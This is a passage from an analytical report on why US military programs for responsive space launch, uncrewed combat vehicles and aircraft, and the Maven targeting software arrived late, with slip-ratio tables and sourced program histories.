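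TacSat-1 was supposed to fly in 2004 on the first launch of a small rocket from SpaceX, then a new company. The rocket was late, and then officials at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California put the launch on hold because a billion-dollar satellite was waiting on a nearby pad. SpaceX's insurance premium rose from about $50,000 to as much as $500,000. The company moved its first launch to an island in the Pacific and chose a different satellite for it, and TacSat-1 never flew.

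Three more TacSats did reach orbit. The table compares their launch dates with the targets GAO recorded in March 2006, using the midpoint of each target period.

| Satellite | Target | Launch | Years promised | Years taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TacSat-2 | May 2007 | December 2006 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| TacSat-3 | Summer 2007 | May 2009 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| TacSat-4 | April 2008 | September 2011 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

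TacSat-2 beat its target, although the project had been delayed once because its managers overestimated how mature the camera was. All three satellites flew on Minotaurs, rockets built partly from retired nuclear missiles. Refitting and preparing each rocket cost $18 million to $23 million, about four times the FALCON goal.

The Taurus rocket was designed to launch on eight days' notice from a flat pad, but The Space Review reported in 2003 that it had flown only six times since 1994. At a conference that year, one industry panelist blamed a lack of satellites to put on such rockets, and another blamed the rockets' price. Both could be right, because high prices reduce demand for launches and low demand keeps prices high. GAO explained that expensive launches encourage engineers to build large satellites that last for many years. Those satellites need few launches, so each rocket stays expensive.

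### An office, five programs and no requirement

Congress pushed the Pentagon to open an Operationally Responsive Space office, which began work in 2007. Its legal mission covered low-cost satellites and launch vehicles for "on-demand space support and reconstitution", meaning the replacement of lost satellites. In April 2008 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no plan for investing in the effort, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In 2011 the office launched ORS-1, a reconnaissance satellite for American commanders in the Middle East and Afghanistan, but it had taken more than two years to prepare.

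By 2015, 13 years after the Air Force's statement of need, three Pentagon offices were running five programs to develop launchers for small satellites. GAO found none of them ready to move into production and fielding. Congress had asked for a single plan, but defense officials said they could not write one without a formal requirement for responsive launch, and no existing space program had such a requirement. Strategic Command, which would have used the satellites, said the threat was too uncertain for it to define its needs. A working launcher would therefore have faced the same valley of death, leaving development with no service committed to buying it.

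None of the best-known projects got that far.

| Project | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Super Strypi, Operationally Responsive Space office | Launch small satellites cheaply from a rail | Failed soon after liftoff on its only flight, in November 2015 |
| ALASA, DARPA | Launch 100 pounds from under a fighter jet, on a day's notice, for less than $1 million | DARPA dropped the rocket in 2015 after its propellant exploded in ground tests |
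| XS-1, DARPA | Fly a reusable spaceplane ten times in ten days | Boeing, the builder, withdrew in January 2020 |
| DARPA Launch Challenge | Pay a company up to $10 million for a second launch within weeks of its first, from a different site and with little notice of the details | The last competitor, Astra, called off its first launch in March 2020, and DARPA ended the contest with no winner |

Engineering or business trouble, rather than weak demand, stopped ALASA and XS-1. DARPA paid for both without waiting for a requirement.

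### Victus Nox

The Space Force, created in 2019, opened an office called Space Safari in 2021 to answer urgent needs in orbit. That June it launched a satellite 21 days after the order, using a Pegasus, a rocket first flown in 1990. So the military could have launched a satellite on three weeks' notice much earlier if it had paid to keep one ready along with a Pegasus.

The next mission, Victus Nox, launched on September 14, 2023, 27 hours after the order. Firefly Aerospace supplied the rocket and Boeing's subsidiary Millennium Space Systems the satellite. According to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force successfully concludes VICTUS NOX Tactically Responsive Space mission*, the teams had already spent just under a year preparing, counted from the award of the contracts. In that time, Millennium took the satellite from an active production line and added a sensor for observing other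 objects in orbit, and the teams obtained the radio frequency, the operating approvals and the certificates for rocket and satellite.

The companies then stood by until September 8, when the Space Force activated them. They spent 57 hours moving the satellite 165 miles from the factory to Vandenberg, fueling it and testing it. They waited on alert until September 13, when the Space Force gave them the orbit and ordered the launch. The 27 hours cover only the work after that order, which was to enclose the satellite in the nose cone, attach it to the rocket and launch. The satellite was ready to work 37 hours after reaching orbit.

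Activation, launch and preparation in orbit took a total of 121 hours, or about five days. The calendar time was about eight days because of the wait on alert. The mission took a year from the contracts, roughly as long as the Naval Research Laboratory had needed to build TacSat-1 two decades earlier. The new achievement was having a rocket ready along with the satellite.

### Victus Haze

In April 2024 the Space Force hired Rocket Lab and True Anomaly for a mission in which their two satellites would inspect each other. *Space Force picks satellite providers for rapid delivery mission* (Albon, 2024) gave 2025 as the launch date. The short-notice launch took place on June 19, 2026, so the mission took 2.2 years to launch instead of the promised 1.2 or so, a slip ratio of 1.8.

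Rocket Lab built its satellite, Puma, within 18 months. The Space Force raised the company's readiness, then ordered it onto alert, a step that took less than 48 hours. Later it gave Rocket Lab a previously undisclosed orbit and 24 hours to launch. The company's Electron rocket lifted off from New Zealand in 16 hours and 42 minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Mission Goes from Orders to Launch* (2026), Rocket Lab had Puma ready for its first maneuver after 37 hours and 36 minutes. The deadline was 72 hours.

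Some of the improvement of about ten hours over Victus Nox may come from the difference in orbits rather than faster work. For Victus Nox, Firefly met its goal of being ready within 24 hours and launched at the first opportunity the orbit allowed.

Puma then approached True Anomaly's satellite, Jackal, and photographed it. Rocket Lab said in a July video, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Space tag* (2026), that this took under 59 hours. The chase was more realistic than earlier tests, in which the target was usually a dead satellite or one that the chaser had released. The Space Force set the objectives, but neither company knew exactly how the other's satellite would behave.

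Jackal was due to fly on Firefly's Alpha rocket, but two accidents in 2025 grounded Alpha for nearly a year. True Anomaly instead bought a place on an ordinary SpaceX flight carrying other satellites, which launched on May 3. As a result, only half of Victus Haze tested a launch at short notice.

### A capability or a series of demonstrations?

The Victus missions do not count as fielding because no regular unit runs them. Space Safari is a procurement office. A test squadron led the first operations of the Victus Nox satellite, and the companies in Victus Haze operate their own satellites. Space Force personnel will use the Haze satellites for training.

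The program has a budget line, but it pays for prototypes. The Department of the Air Force's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) lists $43.6 million for the program in fiscal 2025 and $164.8 million in fiscal 2026, of which $135 million came from a one-time spending law. The request for fiscal 2027 is $86.3 million. Breaking Defense reports a total of $300 million for fiscal 2027 through 2031, which leaves an average of about $53 million a year after 2027. Firefly's contract to launch the next mission, Victus Sol, is worth $21.81 million, so $53 million would pay for two such launches a year and almost nothing for satellites.

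The rockets were on call only for the demonstrations. Before Victus Nox, the companies had to be ready at any time during a six-month period, according to Aviation Week's *Space Safari’s Victus Nox Approaches ‘Hot Standby’ Phase*. The Space Force has said that Victus Haze could lead to production orders for more satellites, but has not described any plans in detail.

Twelve days after Victus Nox, Lieutenant Colonel MacKenzie Birchenough, who ran Space Safari, said the launch put the Space Force on track to have the capability in 2026. "The processes, the procedures, the technology, everything is there," she said in Defense Daily's *VICTUS NOX Success Supports 2026 Goal For Tactically Responsive Space Operations*. But Aviation Week's *Rocket Lab Launches Second USSF Victus Haze Spacecraft* (2026) reported in June that Victus Sol would be the first operational mission and the Space Force would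 call it up at some future date. Unless Sol goes on alert by the end of December, the service will miss its 2026 goal.

Outsiders may not notice if the program becomes operational. Colonel Bryon McClain, who oversees it, told Aviation Week that it would probably get "a lot more quiet" at that point. He also argued that a tested process, including the ability to recover when something goes wrong, matters more than any particular satellite. By that measure the program has already achieved a good deal, since two companies can now launch within about a day. But the process needs a year or more of preparation, so it would help in a war only if the Space Force had paid for that preparation beforehand.

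Short-notice launch is still an open case because Victus Sol, which would count as a first deployment, has not yet happened. As of December 2026, the wait has been a little over three years since Victus Nox in September 2023, or about 24 years since the Air Force's 2002 requirement. Most of those 24 years passed before anyone had demonstrated a launch within hours. The White House's 2026 *National Space Transportation Policy* gave the Pentagon 180 days to study what prevents launches "within 48 hours of need".

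The Space Force is also trying an alternative to launching on short notice. Victus Surgo and Victus Salo, due in the first half of 2027, will put highly maneuverable satellites into orbit on ordinary commercial flights and leave them there until the service needs them. A satellite already in orbit may reach a suspicious object sooner than one still on the ground. If this works, it will weaken the case for keeping rockets on call, at least for inspections. But an enemy could track and attack the waiting satellites, so they would be less reliable as replacements for lost satellites.

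### What commercial rockets solved

Both Victus launches used commercial rockets, Electron and Alpha, that also serve other customers, and both succeeded where the Pentagon's dedicated launchers had failed. Brian Rogers, a Rocket Lab vice president, told Breaking Defense that his company's mission had needed no "hugely expensive" custom technology and that the government was mainly providing a training ground. Rocket Lab also launches from its own site, so it avoids scheduling conflicts like the one that delayed TacSat-1. The Pentagon similarly buys much of its AI from companies that developed it for a wider market.

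Commercial supply had failed before, however. TacSat-1 was waiting for a commercial rocket, and Astra was also a private company. The Pentagon had expected commercial customers to keep Pegasus and Taurus cheap, but there were too few of them. Commercial rockets helped only once a company had one that flew reliably, and Electron had been reaching orbit since 2018. Even then, the Space Force had to pay companies to finish the paperwork early and wait for the order to launch.

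Programs that rely on commercial rockets can also be delayed when those rockets fail. Alpha's accidents delayed Victus Haze, and Spaceflight Now's *Firefly Aerospace pushes debut of Alpha Block 2 rocket* (2026) reported in August that the upgraded version would not fly before the last quarter of the year. Firefly plans to use that version on a later Victus mission. A second supplier reduces that risk. SpaceX's shared flights were a useful substitute ride for Jackal, but they leave on a fixed schedule for an orbit that suits the main customer.

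Small rockets also limit what the military can replace. Electron lifts about 300 kilograms to low orbit, while a new GPS satellite weighs about four tonnes at launch and has to reach a much higher orbit. To replace its main satellites on short notice, the Pentagon would first have to divide their work among many small ones. GAO warned in 2015 that such a change could raise costs and require expensive changes to the ground systems.

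## Uncrewed vehicles and aircraft

In October 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of American ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015. More than a decade after that deadline, the Army has not equipped a regular unit with uncrewed combat vehicles. Uncrewed aircraft have done better. Ukraine has used small drones that steer themselves into a target since about 2024, and in June 2026 the US Air Force placed its first order for jet drones meant to fight alongside crewed fighters.

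Software was not always the obstacle. In 2013 the Navy landed a drone on an aircraft carrier with nobody steering it, but still has no drone in service that can do the same.

### Degrees of autonomy

A person steers a remotely controlled machine the whole way over a radio link or a cable. A machine with automated navigation follows a route or finds a place that a person has chosen. With automated terminal guidance, a person picks the target and the machine steers itself over the last stretch. A machine that selects and engages targets searches an area and attacks whatever fits its instructions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous only if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

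All four abilities are old.

| Ability | Early example | In service from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Goliath, a German demolition charge on tracks, steered through a cable | 1942 |
| Automated navigation | Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that compared the ground below it with a stored map | 1983 |
| Automated terminal guidance | Maverick, an American missile whose television camera stayed locked on a target the pilot had chosen | 1972 |
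| Selecting and engaging targets | Phalanx, an American ship's gun that finds and shoots at incoming missiles | 1980 |

The Phalanx uses radar to track both the missile and its own bullets, and corrects its aim until the bullets hit. It has an automatic mode because a person could not react fast enough to each missile, but a sailor decides when to turn that mode on. The Navy first tried a prototype on a ship in 1973, about seven years before it fielded the system. In the 1990s Israel was already exporting the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto any radar that starts transmitting.

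These weapons could operate without human judgment because their targets are easy to recognize. Few harmless objects fly low toward a warship at close to the speed of sound, and a radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. Even so, in a 1996 exercise a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. The crew ejected safely. A tank hidden among trees near civilian trucks is much harder to recognize.

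The military has therefore had autonomous weapons since 1980 or does not yet have them, depending on which ability is meant and in what surroundings. Forecasters need to specify both.

### The 2015 goal for ground vehicles

Congress set the goal for ground vehicles in *Public Law 106–398* (2000), the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001. The act also set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack far behind enemy lines, be uncrewed by 2010. The goals required only remote control, so a vehicle that a soldier drove from a distance would have counted. The committee that proposed the goals added $246.3 million to speed up the work, a small sum for replacing thousands of vehicles.

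Remote driving was a poor substitute for a crew. The driver sees the ground through a camera, after a slight delay, and loses control of the vehicle if an enemy jams the radio. Remote driving also frees few soldiers for other work, since somebody still has to drive. The military needed vehicles that could drive themselves, and DARPA organized races across the desert to find out how close engineers were to building them.

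In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize. DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of satellite navigation points, so the vehicles only had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles. None finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little more than seven miles.

In October 2005, five of 23 vehicles finished a similar 132-mile course. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, averaging about 19 miles per hour. Its laser scanners could measure the ground only a short distance ahead, so its software learned what safe ground looked like from the patch the lasers had just measured, then searched the camera image for similar ground farther away. This allowed the car to drive faster.

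The large improvement in 19 months made the 2015 goal look reachable, but the course was a desert track with no traffic or enemy, and DARPA had supplied the route. A combat vehicle has to leave the track, choose its own way through ditches and undergrowth, and keep going under fire.

As 2015 approached, Army acquisition chief Heidi Shyu said the service would fall well short of the goal. According to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*, she called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. She added that ground robots had been useful for certain missions, such as neutralizing roadside bombs. The Army bought thousands of bomb-disposal robots for Iraq and Afghanistan. These robots are useful with almost no autonomy because they move at walking pace, controlled by a nearby soldier, and keep that soldier away from the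 explosion.

The Army twice tried to build ground robots closer to what Congress had wanted. Future Combat Systems, a family of vehicles and sensors that it began developing in 2003, was to include armed robots. Gates cancelled the program's crewed vehicles in 2009, and the Army dropped the last armed robot in 2011. Its next attempt, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, was due to reach soldiers in fiscal 2028. In trials, each robot needed two soldiers in another vehicle, one to drive it and one to operate its weapon. The Army ended the program in 2025. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, objected that each vehicle would cost about $3 million and that a drone worth several hundred dollars could destroy it.

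### From the X-47B to the MQ-25

The 2010 goal for aircraft failed for other reasons. The Air Force and the Navy had been developing uncrewed combat aircraft together, but in 2006 the Air Force left to pursue a new bomber. The Navy carried on alone with the X-47B, a tailless jet built by Northrop Grumman.

An X-47B landed on the carrier USS George H.W. Bush on July 10, 2013, about two years later than planned. Landing on a carrier is hard for a pilot because the runway is short, moving forward and heaving with the sea. The ship and the aircraft exchanged precise satellite positions, and the aircraft's computers worked out the approach. After landing twice that day, the aircraft detected a fault in one of its navigation computers on a third approach and flew to an airfield ashore, as designed. In 2015 an X-47B also refueled autonomously in flight.

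The X-47B had done what the Navy asked of it, but the program ended because officials and members of Congress could not agree on a mission for the drone that would follow. They had argued for years over whether it should be a stealthy bomber for defended airspace or a cheaper aircraft for surveillance. In its February 2016 budget request, the Navy chose a tanker instead, because its Super Hornet fighters were spending many of their flights refueling one another and a drone could take over that work.

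Boeing won the contract for the tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray, in August 2018, and the Navy expected initial capability in 2024. A test aircraft that Boeing had built with its own money flew in 2019, and in June 2021 it refueled a fighter, which counts as the demonstration under this report's definition. The first aircraft of the Navy's own design did not fly until April 2026.

Program officials told GAO that the two-and-a-half-year delay to initial capability came from difficulties in building the first test aircraft, including wiring tests and vibration monitoring, and in getting parts approved. A strike by Boeing's machinists from August to November 2025 probably added seven months to production of the test aircraft. Late software for the ground control station also contributed to the delay.

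The program has moved faster since the flight. The Navy approved production in May and gave Boeing a $562 million contract for the first three aircraft, with deliveries from 2029 (Naval News, *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray*, 2026). In October the carrier USS Ronald Reagan took control of an MQ-25 more than 2,100 miles away while at sea (Seapower, *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station*, 2026). In November the Navy and Boeing were still preparing to take the aircraft to a carrier for the first time (Aviation Week, *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*).

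If deliveries stay on schedule, the first production drone meant for carriers will arrive at least 15 years after the X-47B's landing. Five and a half years have already passed since the refueling in 2021.

The Navy's Orca, an uncrewed minelaying submarine about the size of a railroad car, was delayed by about five years, according to GAO. GAO attributes the delay to problems finding materials and building the pressure vessels that protect the equipment at depth. Boeing, the contractor, had already written the software for an earlier vehicle. The Navy received the first prototype in September 2025, before Boeing had finished it, so that testing could begin.

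### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force is now buying the kind of aircraft the 2000 act called for, but it intends them to fly themselves. These Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) will accompany crewed fighters and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the pilots.

In April 2024 the Air Force hired General Atomics and Anduril, a newer defense company, to build prototypes. Both companies' prototypes flew in 2025. One of General Atomics' aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026, and the company resumed flying about six weeks later with a software fix. On June 17 the Air Force gave both companies production contracts, four months ahead of schedule, for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that each should cost less than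 about $30 million, a third of the price of an F-35.

An Anduril prototype had fired an air-to-air missile by September, and *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported on December 2 that a General Atomics prototype had also fired one. These tests show that the drones can carry and release the weapon. Whether they can fight usefully beside a pilot depends on the mission software, which the Air Force is buying separately.

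The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes how the service will buy software for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Six companies may sell the software, and all must follow a government-owned design standard so that the Air Force can move software from one type of drone to another. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, have six months to develop their software before the Air Force narrows the field. It will pick a main supplier by summer 2027 and pay the full license fee only if the software satisfies the people who use it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the winner must have met the standard for initial capability by that summer.

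Buying the aircraft and the software separately means that a software delay need not hold up the aircraft. The number of aircraft delivered will therefore be a poor measure of progress on autonomy. By 2030 the Air Force could have 150 drones that follow a fighter on simple instructions, and count them as a success, while the harder software was still in development.

The service has already raised its targets and now plans to have at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Delivering 150 between June 2026 and the end of 2029 would take about 43 a year, and reaching 500 by the end of 2032 would then take almost 120 a year.

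The Navy is further behind. On August 31, 2026, it asked companies for ideas for its own CCA. It wants two working prototypes. The first is to fly within two years of a contract, and certification for carrier operations, through tests ashore, is to follow within three years of the contract (DefenseScoop, *Navy kicks off search for first increment of CCA drones*, 2026). Each aircraft is to carry up to four 2,500-pound weapons under its wings and use the control system built for the MQ-25. Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Navy RFI Details Plans for Carrier Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, reports that the Navy would accept a design without internal weapons bays, which would save money but give up some stealth.

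Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone*, point out that the X-47B was supposed to lead to a heavily armed, long-range carrier drone for defended airspace. If the Navy signed a contract in early 2027 and kept to its schedule, the new prototypes would qualify ashore in early 2030, more than 16 years after the X-47B landed on a carrier.

### Replicator and Drone Dominance

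On August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to counter China's larger forces with many cheap drones. The goal was to field thousands of autonomous systems in the air and at sea within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing more of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

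In December 2024, Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said that Replicator was on track to provide "multiple thousands" of drones by July 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator 'on Track' to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*). The unit, a Pentagon office that specializes in buying commercial technology, ran the project.

Officials' statements suggest that hundreds of drones had been delivered by the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had run the project until early that summer, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) quotes him as declaring the mission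 accomplished, but that holds only if orders count, and Hicks had promised to field the drones. The exact number is classified, The Washington Times (2025) reported, so outsiders cannot tell when the thousands arrived or calculate a slip ratio.

According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarized by Responsible Statecraft, the causes included systems that were unreliable, too expensive, or too slow to build in quantity. Some were unfinished, or existed only as a concept, when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in one attack. Most of these are ordinary problems of manufacturing and immature designs, which GAO also finds in fast-track programs. The missing command software is a serious failure of autonomy, because thousands of drones would have been very expensive to use if each had needed its own operator.

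The Pentagon then handed Replicator to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. In late 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised more from a separate program, Drone Dominance, which was to deliver tens of thousands of small attack drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* lays out four rounds of competition, called gauntlets. In the first, companies were to build 30,000 drones at $5,000 each by July 2026, and the price was to fall to $2,300 as orders grew.

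Deliveries started slowly. In June the Pentagon accepted its first batch of drones and had shipped nearly 2,000 more (Edwards 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). By August a parts shortage was delaying deliveries from the first-round winners (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). In September the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the second-round winners (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Hegseth's goal for 2026 is for deliveries, so meeting it depends on how many drones arrive by the end of December.

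The Pentagon also announced in November that it had sent more than 25,000 "autonomous and counter-drone systems" to the Middle East during 2026, for about $782 million. That total is less impressive as a measure of autonomy, because most of the systems were for stopping enemy drones. *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists more than 24,000 of those, about 1,300 attack drones, and just over 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles.

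One attack drone did arrive quickly. In December 2025 the U.S. military deployed its first squadron of one-way attack drones to the Middle East (Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026)). The squadron flies LUCAS, a cheap drone similar to Iran's Shahed. The Pentagon had first displayed LUCAS in public less than five months earlier. LUCAS needs little autonomy because it mainly flies to a location chosen in advance.

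### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

Ukraine had an urgent reason to automate the last part of a drone's flight. Its pilots steer small explosive drones through a video link, which Russian jamming often cuts just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when a drone flies low. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks the drone's camera onto the target from hundreds of meters away. A small computer then compares successive images and keeps steering toward the target if the link fails.

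Ukrainian companies were testing such guidance on small drones in 2023, and soldiers were using it in combat in 2024. The lag was about a year, although nobody has published the date of a first successful test. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024. That was half a percent of the roughly two million drones it bought that year. Ukraine was very fast to first use, but most of its drones still depended on a pilot until the end of the flight. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German software company, announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 more guidance kits.

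Bondar estimated that the guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An army needs almost seven drones per hit at 15 percent and fewer than two at 75 percent. If a drone costs $500 and a guidance kit adds $100, each hit costs about $3,300 without the kit and $800 with it.

The real gain from the kits is probably less than fivefold. In October 2024 an official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology agency, told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent. He predicted about 80 percent for AI-guided drones, which would double the hit rate of a unit that starts at 40 percent. The figures come from officials and developers with an interest in the technology, and no one has published a controlled comparison. Both armies have also adopted drones controlled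 through a thin optical fiber, which jamming cannot disrupt. These drones solve much of the same problem without autonomy, but the fiber adds weight and reduces range.

The Maverick missile used terminal guidance in 1972, but cheap cameras and processors later made it possible to put it on a drone that costs less than a phone. Ukrainian units could try a kit within weeks, throw it away if it failed and tell the maker what had gone wrong. A failed attack cost a few hundred dollars, and pilots were already missing most of their targets, so even an unreliable kit could be an improvement. By contrast, an error in an MQ-25 could destroy an expensive aircraft or kill sailors on a crowded deck.

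### Which delays were failures of autonomy

The table separates the main cause of each delay. The slip ratios are minimums because the promises are still unmet.

| Promise | Result by December 2026 | Slip ratio | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 | None publicly known | Above 2.6 | Mission: the services preferred other aircraft |
| A third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015 | None in regular units | Above 1.7 | Autonomy and cost |
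| MQ-25 in service in 2024 | First production aircraft due in 2029 | Above 1.4 | Vehicle: building and testing the aircraft |
| Replicator's thousands by August 2025 | Hundreds by the deadline; later numbers secret | Unknown | Manufacturing, unfinished designs and command software |

Autonomy was the main barrier only for ground vehicles, which encounter far more obstacles than aircraft do. Aircraft could already fly and land themselves, and better software would have done little to speed up the MQ-25.

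But other causes can obscure failures of autonomy. The Army could attribute its cancellation of the Robotic Combat Vehicle to the vehicle's price and the threat from cheap drones. If the robot had driven and fought with little supervision, though, one soldier could have commanded several, and $3 million might have seemed a fair price for a vehicle that saved a crew.

By contrast, the X-47B's landing settled the hardest technical question about flying drones from carriers, but the Navy then took two and a half years to decide what it wanted a drone for and another two and a half to hire a company to build it. Better software in the aircraft could not have shortened those five years.

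## Project Maven and chatbots in the US military

Software can reach troops without a new aircraft, ship or gun, so it should arrive faster than a carrier drone or a laser. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to identify objects in drone video, and troops in the Middle East were using its first models that December. But the Pentagon signed a contract for the wider system, covering several major commands, only in 2024. Chatbots spread much faster once the department bought them. GenAI.mil, a site that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 and had about 1.5 million users six months later.

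### What Maven does

American drones record far more video than analysts can watch. Cameron Stanley, who once led Maven and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, said that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

To build Maven's first models, people labelled objects such as vehicles and buildings in still images, and engineers adjusted the models until the models' labels matched the human ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, 150,000 images had been labelled by December 2017. In a new image, a model marks each object it detects and scores how well it fits a category. Engineers set the threshold score above which a detection appears on an analyst's screen. A lower threshold catches more real targets but produces more false alarms.

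Suppose a model searches video containing 10,000 objects, of which 20 are tanks. If it finds 60 percent of the tanks and mistakes 1 percent of the other objects for tanks, it reports 12 real tanks and about 100 false ones. An analyst can check 112 detections much faster than 10,000 objects, so even an inaccurate model saves time. But it misses eight tanks, and a commander who attacked every detection would mostly hit objects that aren't tanks.

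The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, also handles the steps after detection. It combines video, satellite images, troop positions and supply records in one display. A user clicks on a detection to turn it into a possible target, and the software proposes ways to attack it and available weapons. The user then picks an option and passes the task on.

The chain of command still has to approve each strike, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. A former senior defense official warned in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that this could change if commanders began directing attacks from the platform instead of using it to suggest targets for people to review.

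### From drone video to every command

Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work created Project Maven in a memo dated April 26, 2017, according to sdquebec.ca's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018). Google supplied some of the early image recognition. In 2018, after thousands of its employees objected, the company said it would not renew the contract. Other companies continued the work.

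The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps turned Maven from a tool for watching video into one for choosing targets. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which the U.S. Department of War says grew out of a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters. Later exercises ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, interviewed people who had built and used the system. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), she attributes much of the system's success to a 90-day cycle in which engineers updated the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the engineers fixed the problems. The officer in charge set goals instead of fixed requirements, so the team could drop an idea that failed. At least 21 companies took part.

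NATO members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. In February 2024 an official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. NATO bought its own version of the Maven software in 2025.

That May the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. It initially covered five of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in one region or for one function, such as transport. A year later the department raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

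The Maven Smart System is still spreading. Marine Corps organizations have been under orders since October 1, 2026, to give accounts to all authorized personnel, Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Coast Guard is also pursuing the system, Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

Maven was slow to gain formal status. In October 2022, an official blamed Congress for delaying its transfer to new offices (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). According to Palantir, part of the project became a program of record in 2023 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record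 by the end of September.

Funding is further behind. The Pentagon planned to spend just over $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the budget program that pays for Maven, and requested more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). As of early December, Congress had not passed a full-year budget for fiscal 2027.

Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had succeeded because it had "very little structure" and would probably have grown more slowly as a program of record. She also blamed its lack of program status for shortages of computing power and formal training. Both can be true, because loose rules suit software that one corps is still developing, but a hundred thousand users need annual funding for training and support.

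### How well it works

Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The comparison probably overstates the saving in staff, because the corps was shooting at practice targets in an exercise, and some of the 2003 staff may have done work that an exercise leaves out.

The detection models were less impressive. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that the corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which fell below 30 percent in snow. Soldiers told Probasco's team that changing weather had degraded an algorithm and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. Image recognition has advanced since then, so these figures probably understate what Maven can do now.

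The war with Iran was a much larger test. Stanley said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This is good evidence that the military relied on Maven in a major war, but weaker evidence of how much Maven contributed, because the number of targets struck also depends on the supply of aircraft and munitions. Stanley's figure also does not measure how many strikes hit the wrong target.

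Stanley also said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its data on supplies and purchasing to prepare for a war lasting months.

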